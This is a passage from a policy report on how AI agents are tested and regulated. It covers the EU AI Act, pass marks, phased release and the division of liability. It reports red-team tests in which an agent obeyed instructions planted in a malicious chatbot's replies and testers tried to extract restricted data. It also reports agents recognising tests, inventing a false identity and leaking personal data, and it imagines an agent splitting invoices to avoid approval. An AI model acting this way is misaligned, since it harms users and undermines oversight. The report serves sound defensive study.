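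The EU AI Act is the only law in the table. Its Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before they go on the market or into service, and earlier in development where appropriate. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that pays invoices probably would not.

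Article 60 governs optional testing under real-world conditions outside the supervised programmes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. It does not create a general duty to test. A provider that chooses this method needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which would be hard for an agent that sends real emails or pays real suppliers.

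Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and document adversarial tests. These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, adds independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. But these tests concern the model and severe harms, so the manufacturer can learn little from them about whether its agent will follow the rules for paying suppliers.

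Deployers therefore need their own tests, even for an agent they buy. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test whether staff could use its internal agent to obtain data they were not allowed to see. IMDA describes how Knovel used seven accounts with different access to four areas of the business. Testers logged in to a restricted account and gradually steered the conversation towards forbidden subjects. For example, they used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. They also showed the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. A model developer could not have run this test, because the access rules belonged to City Developments.

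### Realistic environments that stay closed

IMDA wants the test environment to resemble the real one as closely as possible, but warns against giving an untested agent tools that affect the outside world. In its main example, Google and three Singapore agencies (IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency) tried using computer-use agents to check government websites for faults, test the safety of chatbots, and help citizens apply for social assistance.

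For the chatbot work, the team collected real prompts that people had used to bypass chatbots' safeguards. The agent handled different languages and formats well, but it read the screen through screenshots and had trouble copying long replies accurately. The team also tested it on real chatbots, some in a staging environment, which showed whether it could refresh a session or retry after hitting a usage limit.

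The team then built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions for the agent. In some cases the agent obeyed and visited whatever web address the chatbot gave it. A general test of web browsing might have missed this attack, which depends on the agent's job of talking to chatbots that strangers control.

In the social-assistance trial, the agent often included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered them relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. The team could then write more specific instructions to address those mistakes. IMDA gives no failure rates for the trial, so the trial is more useful for designing tests than for judging how safe the agents were.

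Simulated tools avoid real damage but can distort test results. Baek and colleagues ran most of their tools as local copies, which let them invent customer data and set the dates, but they used a real Slack workspace because Slack was hard to copy. Test environments that are meant to be closed may also have gaps. A testing company's misconfiguration let OpenAI's agents reach the internet, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*.

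### No document sets a pass mark

IMDA recommends running tests repeatedly and on varied data, but does not specify a number of runs or an acceptable failure rate. Neither do ASD and its partners or the red-teaming guide. GovTech uses numerical thresholds, but they apply to ratings of a risk's impact and likelihood, and they determine which risks need controls, not whether an agent passes a test. In a worked example by Khoo and colleagues, a company building a research assistant sets the threshold at 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, which leaves 10 of 38 risks to address.

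NIST's risk framework deliberately leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. Its 2024 companion profile for generative AI recommends setting minimum thresholds as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment, but doesn't specify any. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a pass mark. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers set these thresholds themselves, but must do so before they see the results.

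A single figure for all agents would make little sense because a wrong payment does more harm than a clumsy meeting summary. But without any figure, a company can call an agent "tested" after a handful of good runs. As with the 300 supervised actions in the previous section, 300 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 20 times a day if it ran 2,000 times a day.

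A convenient approximation is to divide three by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks, each repeated ten times. If the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the company has learned about only 30 cases, and the plausible failure rate rises to nearly 10 per cent. In the laptop task, for example, two models broke a rule in every run.

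Longer tasks need a stricter standard for each step. As the first section showed, if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is about 60 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require each step to succeed about 99.98 per cent of the time, or fail about once in 5,000. Showing this by testing individual steps would take about 15,000 steps without an error. Testing 300 complete runs of 50 steps without an error would take the same amount of work, but the steps within a run would not need to be independent.

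Companies also have to decide what counts as a pass. In the Singapore–Korea evaluation, agents met 74 to 94 per cent of the criteria for completing their tasks and at least 80 per cent of those for safety. But they met every criterion in only 15 to 58 per cent of runs, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment. Vendors would presumably prefer to advertise the share of criteria met, because it is higher than the share of runs that met them all.

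Test results also depend on the environment in which the agent runs. The two institutes used the same models, tasks and criteria but built their environments separately. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model produced fully correct and safe runs 58 per cent of the time in Singapore's environment and 35 per cent in Korea's. It handled data safely in nearly every run in both environments, so almost all of the difference came from how well it completed the tasks. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the agent would have passed only in Singapore's environment.

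### What the 2025 joint exercise found about grading

The Singapore–Korea evaluation followed a larger exercise in 2025 by members of an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says the purpose was more to learn how to test agents than to measure particular models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

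In tests for fraud and leaks, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were malicious requests. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden instruction, or were easy to carry out unsafely. The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent.

These figures include failures other than harmful behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, could not operate its tools. Agents failed to execute about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. Flaws in the test caused some failures. For instance, a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept the search terms that work on the real site.

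Two more models graded the results, and human reviewers graded them separately. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

A lenient grader also weakens the calculation about clean runs. If it detects only 80 per cent of failures, then after 300 runs with no recorded failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.25 per cent, or 25 failures a day. IMDA suggests using fixed rules to check structured steps such as tool calls, and models or people to judge an agent's reasoning. Baek and colleagues made grading easier by asking their grading model narrow questions, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software), rather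 than whether it contained "sensitive information".

In the cybersecurity tests, a model's result on the same puzzle often changed between attempts. Two models tried each of 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model solved 57 per cent of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and for the other model the figure was 49 per cent. Repeating the tests made the results more certain, with most of that gain coming from the first five attempts.

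Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests could count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This scoring suits a test of hacking ability, because an attacker may need only one success, but it would badly overstate the reliability of a payments agent. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, but has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten.

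### Phased release and retesting

No test set covers every situation an agent will face, so IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually, as do ASD and its partners. A company can start with trained users, a few approved tools or lower-risk systems.

GovTech released coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave its own staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Staff could not connect the agents to MCP servers and could use them only on less sensitive systems. GovTech added Claude Code in April 2026. Meanwhile, it set up central logging and a way to connect to approved MCP servers, and had red teams attack its safeguards. It then began a second phase, which will extend the agents to developers in other government agencies and later to outside contractors.

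A phased release also tests the agent on real cases. Suppose the manufacturer sends 5 per cent of 2,000 daily runs to a new agent that fails 1 per cent of the time. It should expect about one failure a day, instead of the 20 it would get with a full release, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure within three days. Somebody still has to notice the failure, which may take weeks if it is a payment to the wrong supplier.

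Changes to an agent can make earlier results out of date. IMDA tells companies to define in advance what will trigger a review:

- Technical triggers include a new model or a modified tool.
- Environmental triggers include a change in the business or in the kind of work the agent receives.
- Performance triggers include worse results or unusual behaviour.
- Regulatory triggers are changes in the rules the company must follow.

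IMDA proposes matching the review to the risk. A new model or a change in autonomy may need a full review, while a prompt adjustment may need only a light one. But IMDA also warns that a small change to a prompt can have large effects. If the manufacturer told its agent to "avoid late payments wherever possible", the agent might start splitting invoices to stay under the approval limit. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change, however minor, would be an easy precaution.

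The EU AI Act has a narrower trigger for reassessment. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented in its original assessment do not count, even if the system continues to learn in use, so the quality of the original plan is very important.

### Can tests predict behaviour in use?

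A failed test is often enough to show that a system is unfit for release, but a pass is weaker evidence that it is fit, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as ASD and its partners warn. If an agent recognises half of the 300 test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 150 are evidence of its normal behaviour. The plausible failure rate then doubles to 2 per cent, or 40 failures a day.

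The joint exercises found few clear cases of agents recognizing that they were being tested. Seah and colleagues counted at least two among the larger model's English tasks and five among the smaller model's. Baek and colleagues also found that agents rarely mentioned being in a simulation. These counts are minimums, because an agent can notice a test without writing that it has.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent look less safe than it is. In the 2025 exercise, an agent agreed to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It described the task as an exercise and advised using "such simulations responsibly". The test does not show whether the agent would have refused if it had believed the application was real.

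More realistic tools make a test harder for an agent to recognise. Varying the timing and conditions, as ASD and its partners recommend, can also help. A company can also compare test results with live records of the same kind of work. If the payments agent asks for approval on 8 per cent of test invoices but only 2 per cent of similar real ones, the tests are a poor guide to its behaviour, whatever the reason.

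Live records, by contrast, may contain no examples of the rare events that matter most. The manufacturer might go a year without receiving a fraudulent invoice. It could occasionally send a fake one to the live mailbox, after telling the bank to block the payment, and check whether the agent changes the supplier's account number.

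## Who is responsible and which rules are binding

The EU AI Act is the only one of the main documents that is law, and its duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. The others are advice, policy or promises. Data protection, contract and negligence law already cover much of the harm an agent can do.

### When an agent is high-risk under EU law

The EU AI Act does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that they are not a separate category, because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

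Under the EU AI Act, an agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or credit decisions about individuals. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people.

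An agent's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) consider instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. If these present an agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. A clause that forbids using the agent for hiring decisions is not enough if the advertising shows it ranking applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

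*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an invoice-processing agent such as the manufacturer's as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. That entry in Annex III concerns individuals, so the agent could decide which companies may pay late without becoming high-risk, but would become high-risk if it decided which private customers may buy on credit. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives another example of a new task changing an agent's status. A document summariser may be subject to few requirements until a company connects it to hiring records and uses it to rank applicants.

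Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk category. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that the Commission would treat agents that feed data to a decision-making system as part of that system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human approval doesn't change the classification either. X0PA's recruiters make the final choice of candidate, but its agents would probably still be high-risk if the company offered them in the EU.

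### What each company owes under the Act

The Act's "provider" is usually the agent developer. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk agent | Manage risks, test the agent, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment |
| Deployer of a high-risk agent | Follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
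| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All of the above for general-purpose models, plus evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, secure it and report serious incidents |

A provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. For model developers, the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

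Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. An agent that changes through memory and feedback may undergo a substantial modification without anyone releasing new software. Courts cannot test this interpretation until the high-risk duties apply. Until then, Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing everything the agent does to outside systems, everywhere its data goes and everyone it affects.

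A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. If a staffing agency buys a general office agent and has it rank job applicants, the agency has changed the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original vendor must normally supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, and the agency would then have to document and assess an agent it may not be able to inspect.

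Providers and deployers have lighter duties for agents outside the high-risk category. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This would apply to the payments agent if it corresponded with suppliers' staff. The final guidelines on this duty specifically mention agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). All providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty.

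### Which EU dates now apply

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that it did not suspend duties already in force. The main dates are:

- **2 August 2026:** The transparency duties began to apply. The Commission also gained the power to enforce the duties of model developers, including with fines, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.
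- **2 December 2026:** New bans took effect on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Systems already on the market before August also had to meet the rules on marking AI-generated content, as the European Commission (2026) had announced.
- **2 August 2027:** Developers must bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.
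- **2 December 2027:** High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.
- **2 August 2028:** High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products.

A company that launches a recruitment agent in the EU today has about a year before the high-risk duties apply. It may have longer, since the duties cover systems launched before that date only once their design changes significantly. Agent developers often change models and tools, so many would probably lose this exemption quickly.

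### China's policy, standards and promises

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other central bodies issued *Implementation Opinions* on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, those an agent may take with a user's authorisation, and those it may take alone. Under the Opinions, users should keep the right to know what an agent does and to make the final decision.

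The Opinions divide supervision by risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

The Opinions are government policy and create no fines of their own, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal departmental rules can establish penalties. Much of the text directs authorities to study, explore or encourage something, so companies will learn their exact duties only when regulators write more specific rules. The policy also promotes agents, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) links it to a national target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar applications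 by 2027.

Chinese authorities can already act against agent companies under other laws. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that, about two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it. It also says that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation.

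Chinese standards vary in legal force. According to the law firm Han Kun, the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications on 19 May, and eight national documents on connecting agents to one another were published three days later. These eight are "guiding technical documents", a type of voluntary standard. TC260's specification for agents is a draft, so it has no force. The Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and those would bind companies.

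Industry texts are voluntary too. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) is a group standard, which binds only those who agree to adopt it. Members of the AI industry alliance have made promises, such as alerting users to critical operations, but breaking them carries no legal penalty. The Opinions propose voluntary credit ratings for agent companies that could count against those that hide defects, which might give companies more reason to keep such promises.

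### American standards and the White House accord

In the United States, the standards institute NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative aims to promote adoption and "U.S. dominance" in the technology as well as security. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned output as voluntary guidelines.

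In its early publications, NIST mostly asked for views. These included the request for information on agent security, to which Anthropic, Microsoft and others responded, and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards can work for agents. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST had also proposed "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, with separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. The October 2026 guidance on incidents, by NIST and two security agencies, gives companies more specific practices to follow, but it is also voluntary.

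Pillsbury expects NIST's work to influence what government buyers require and what regulators look for in supervised industries. A bank might therefore follow a voluntary identity standard because its supervisor asks about it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary but sets deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which would give the auditors a common minimum to check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The accord concerns large AI companies, and a shop that rents an agent has no duties under it.

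### Voluntary guidance and ordinary liability in Singapore

Singapore's framework states that organisations remain accountable for their agents' actions. This is a principle of good management, and ignoring the framework does not in itself break the law. A company's legal liability depends on other rules, such as Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, which requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data, including data that a contractor handles for them.

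Singapore's Court of Appeal also applied ordinary contract law to automated trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on an exchange, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the reversal was a breach of contract. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This approach suits software that always responds to an input in the same way, but it is harder to apply to an agent that plans its own steps, because the programmer may never have considered the action it took.

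The framework can still matter in a dispute. If a customer sues for negligence, a court may ask what precautions a careful company would have taken, and published guidance is one source of evidence. Following the guidance would help a company's defence but would not guarantee that it succeeds.

### The force of each document

| Document | Force in December 2026 | How it could affect legal duties |
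|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Directly, through fines and orders |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Helps a developer show that it complies with the Act |
| Commission's draft high-risk guidelines | Non-binding draft | Regulators may follow the final version |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Government policy | Regulators may turn parts of it into binding rules |
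| TC260's guideline and the documents on connecting agents | Guidance | A regulator or contract may require them |
| Chinese group standards and industry promises | Voluntary | May become contract terms |
| NIST's initiative and the October 2026 key practices | Voluntary | May influence government purchasing and supervision |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Breaking a public promise could raise claims of deception |
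| Singapore's IMDA and CSA advice, and the Five Eyes guidance | Official advice | Evidence of reasonable care |
| *Singapore Consensus* companion report, Berkeley profile, World Economic Forum guidance, and OWASP and Microsoft catalogues | No legal force | Evidence of known risks and available precautions |
| OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's own documents | No general legal force | A company may repeat them in its contracts |

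### How the documents divide duties

OpenAI's 2023 paper describes three parties, while IMDA now names six, having separated platform providers from system providers in May 2026.

| Party | OpenAI (2023) | EU AI Act | China's Opinions | Singapore (IMDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Principal party | Has duties of its own | Covered by general calls for secure model access | Named, with duties left to contracts |
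| Agent developer | Part of the "system deployer" | Provider, with most of the high-risk duties | Encouraged to regulate itself | Named as "system provider" |
| Platform | No separate role | No separate role | Encouraged to set fair rules and user agreements | Named, with duties left to contracts |
| Tool supplier | No separate role | Must reach a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk agent | Covered by general calls for secure extension tools | Named, with duties left to contracts |
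| Deployer | Part of the "system deployer" | Must oversee and monitor a high-risk agent | Faces stricter rules in sensitive sectors | Remains accountable |
| User | Principal party | No duties in private use | Keeps the final decision | Should use the agent responsibly and report problems |

One company may hold more than one role, and it may depend on many others. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure an agent's safety.

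IMDA advises deployers to define responsibilities in contracts and include terms on security, performance and data protection. They should also ask outside suppliers for a separate identity for each agent, narrowly limited access keys and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

Deployers also need to assign responsibilities internally. IMDA suggests that leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. The accounting firm PwC Singapore applies a similar division to an agent system that drafts reports. A named owner remains accountable for the system's use, a risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for changes in the model, and subject specialists approve the text.

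### One deleted record, followed along the chain

Suppose a furniture retailer in the EU rents a customer-service agent. The agent's developer built it on another company's model and runs it on a cloud platform. The developer connected the agent to the customer database at the retailer's request, using a tool from an outside supplier. A customer asks the agent to delete an old address. The agent calls a function named "remove entry", whose description doesn't mention that it deletes the whole customer record. The customer's order history and warranty disappear.

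The model wrongly predicted what the function would do. A more reliable model might have checked, but the EU's duties for model developers cover documentation and, for the most capable models, severe risks. They do not make the developer responsible for a single wrong tool call. Under OpenAI's 2023 paper, the developer should make its model more reliable, but the paper gives the retailer no way to enforce this.

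The agent developer let the agent delete records without the approval that IMDA and OpenAI's paper both recommend. China's Opinions say an agent must not exceed the user's authorisation, but do not specify which company must prevent this. The EU Act requires human oversight of high-risk agents, but an ordinary customer-service agent is not high-risk.

The platform recorded the deletion as a successful call and raised no alert. IMDA recognises platforms as a separate party but gives them no specific duty to detect a harmful deletion. Under the documents, that job falls to the companies using the platform unless its contract promises such alerts.

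The tool supplier described the function badly and provided no way to undo it. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk agent and its tool supplier to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. This agent isn't high-risk, so the rule doesn't apply. The rule also exempts suppliers that publish free, open-source tools. If the retailer had chosen such a tool, there might be no company to hold to a contract, and an open-source licence usually disclaims liability.

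The frameworks hold the retailer responsible more consistently than any other party. IMDA treats it as accountable for the agent, and the retailer should have tested deletion on a copy of its database before connecting the tool. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives the retailer binding duties as the "controller" of the customer's data. Under that law, accidentally destroying personal data is a breach even if no outsider sees the data. The retailer must record the breach and, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, report it to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it.

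The GDPR gives the retailer a clearer claim against its suppliers than the AI frameworks do. A company that handles personal data on the retailer's behalf must protect the data and report breaches to the retailer. If that company hires another to help, it remains fully liable to the retailer for the second company's work. The agent's developer would therefore be liable for the tool supplier's work if the developer had hired the supplier, but if the retailer had hired the supplier directly, the retailer would have to pursue the supplier itself.

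Contract terms may then decide how much the retailer recovers. Suppose the agent repeats the mistake with 600 customers and rebuilding the records costs €40,000. The contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, which are €12,000. If that limit is valid and nobody else contributes, the retailer pays the remaining €28,000.

The customer did nothing wrong and has no duties under the EU Act, which excludes private use. Whether they can claim compensation depends on what they lost. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers data destroyed by a defective product only if the data was not used for professional purposes. A private person whose own assistant deletes family photographs could therefore have a claim, but the retailer's business records would probably not be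 covered.

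## Studies that compare the frameworks with one another

Studies of these documents reach conclusions that seem to conflict, in large part because they counted different things. Bengio and colleagues find that governments and companies are converging on similar practices for agents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and current frontier safety policies contain no references to agents or autonomous AI systems.

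### How Bengio and colleagues looked for agreement

Bengio and colleagues began with hazards named in a TC260 research report, the Five Eyes guidance, OWASP's Top 10 and academic papers. For each of the ten principles that address these hazards, they used laws, standards and official guidance to show who calls for the principle, and research and developers' documents to show how people apply it. When several sources had independently recommended or adopted a principle, the researchers treated this as a sign of convergence.

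They found the most agreement on controls that developers build in at the design stage: least privilege, traceable identity and audit logs. There were fewer established practices for testing, and the principle on multi-agent systems was among the newest. They call their findings "exploratory".

This method finds agreement more easily than disagreement. The researchers chose cases that illustrate each principle and did not count the frameworks that leave it out. A list of shared principles also cannot show the sharpest dispute among official bodies, which is over whether agents should do anything beyond low-risk work. The method is partly circular too, because the three documents from which the researchers drew hazards are all cited again to support the principle on multi-agent systems.

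Some of the agreement may not be independent, which would make it weaker evidence for the ideas the frameworks share. IMDA staff sat on the steering committee, helped coordinate the writing and worked in the secretariat, and the report cites IMDA's guidance as official support for six of the ten principles. One of the three lead writers works at Concordia AI, whose joint framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory is cited for three. People who write frameworks know them well, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the wider project. But the frameworks also borrow from one another. For instance, IMDA took two of its main concepts from the World Economic Forum, and the Berkeley profile follows NIST.

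### Eighteen frameworks against one list of risks

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares 18 frameworks with a list of risks drawn up by Eticas, a company that audits AI systems and employs all three researchers. Eticas auditors made the comparison by hand and graded each match as exact, close or weaker, where "weaker" means that the framework's provision is broader or narrower than the listed risk, or merely related to it. One of the eight published categories is "Agentic AI", which covers autonomous actions, tool use and failures among several agents.

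| Best match with "Agentic AI" | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Close or exact | OWASP's Top 10, the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for agents, AIUC-1 (a private certification standard for agents), IBM's AI Risk Atlas, AIR 2024 (an academic catalogue of risks) |
| Weaker | EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| None | The other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001, the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention and TC260's general AI safety framework |

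By comparison, 12 of the 18 closely match the category for bias and fairness. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that the binding frameworks predate agents and only partly cover them. An auditor who checks an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore also need an agent-specific framework.

The table supports the advice to auditors better than it supports the explanation based on dates. According to the paper's text, all the frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later, but the auditors also marked AIR 2024 as a close match. A framework can cover a risk before the technology that makes the risk common arrives, especially if the framework uses general terms.

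A framework with a weak match in this row may still have much to offer on agents. Eticas puts record-keeping under governance, and loss of human control under a separate category that it has not yet published. The EU AI Act's duties on logs and human oversight therefore count for little or nothing under "Agentic AI", although both apply to a high-risk agent. TC260's framework gets no match, partly because it sorts risks by source and the auditors could map it only by whole category. Yet Bengio and colleagues cite its call for "circuit breakers" in highly autonomous operations.

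The grading is also generous because one closely matching subcategory is enough to mark the whole category as a close match. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Eticas has published only 32 of its 70 subcategories and keeps most of its testing method private. Eticas also sells the audits that such a method supports, an interest the authors declare. The authors also checked their list against NIST's 12 risks of generative AI and reported direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four and a gap on intellectual property.

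### Comparisons that introduce a new framework

Khoo and colleagues at GovTech compare their framework with three others in an appendix, and say they had no space for more. Their table is most useful for showing why the documents are hard to compare. GovTech's framework analyses an agent's capabilities and is written for governance, product and security teams. An earlier OWASP guide, for security engineers, analyses threats. Google's approach offers principles for security chiefs and people who build systems for companies. An academic proposal by Engin and Hand, mainly for policymakers, tracks authority, autonomy and accountability on continuous scales.

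Khoo and colleagues rate their own framework, GovTech's, as medium to high in how prescriptive it is. Their worked example of a research assistant gives this some support, since it leads from 10 relevant risks to 17 named controls. They also argue that threat modelling is too complex for developers without security training, and that Engin and Hand's scales are hard to put into practice. But they did not test whether developers make fewer mistakes with their framework, and they leave validating its risks and controls empirically to future work.

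Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, compared five frameworks using the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Dividing each task into four gives 16 functions, and Ruan rated each framework's coverage of each function as strong, partial or absent.

| Framework | Functions with strong coverage, out of 16 |
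|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | 12 |
| EU AI Act | 11 |
| IMDA's framework | 4 |
| Berkeley profile | 3 |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | 3 |

All five frameworks cover quality control, which includes testing, monitoring and security. None covers raising and investing capital, or "kinship and socialization", which for agents would include shaping their behaviour before they join a network. Only the convention and the Act provide for settling disputes, both through complaints by people.

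Ruan considers existing frameworks broadly adequate for agents that one company designs and controls. A shop that rents a customer-service agent, for example, can safely ignore the missing advice on capital. The criticism concerns open networks such as the one around OpenClaw, where agents from many owners meet without a central operator. Even there, the gaps found depend largely on the choice of theory. Ruan was the only rater and used the gaps to argue for Ruan's own 16-part design. NIST's initiative was still new in early 2026, so its low score reflects plans more than finished guidance.

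### Why the EU AI Act gets such different marks

The studies' verdicts on the EU AI Act show how much depends on the method.

| Study | What it looked for | Result for the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Support for shared principles | Cited under 7 of 10 principles |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Provisions that match risks specific to agents | Weaker match only |
| Ruan | Functions of a society | Strong on 11 of 16 |
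| Khoo and colleagues | Specific technical measures | Clear principles, but no such measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | References to agents or autonomous systems | None |

The seven principles in the first row include audit logs, human oversight and the ability to stop an agent. Every article that Bengio and colleagues cite for them concerns high-risk systems, so none would cover the manufacturer's payments agent. Some of these articles also match the principles only loosely. Article 13 is cited for traceable identity, but the quoted passages require enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and do not require a unique identifier for each agent. Bengio and colleagues also present Article 60 as requiring a formal testing process, though it governs only optional tests.

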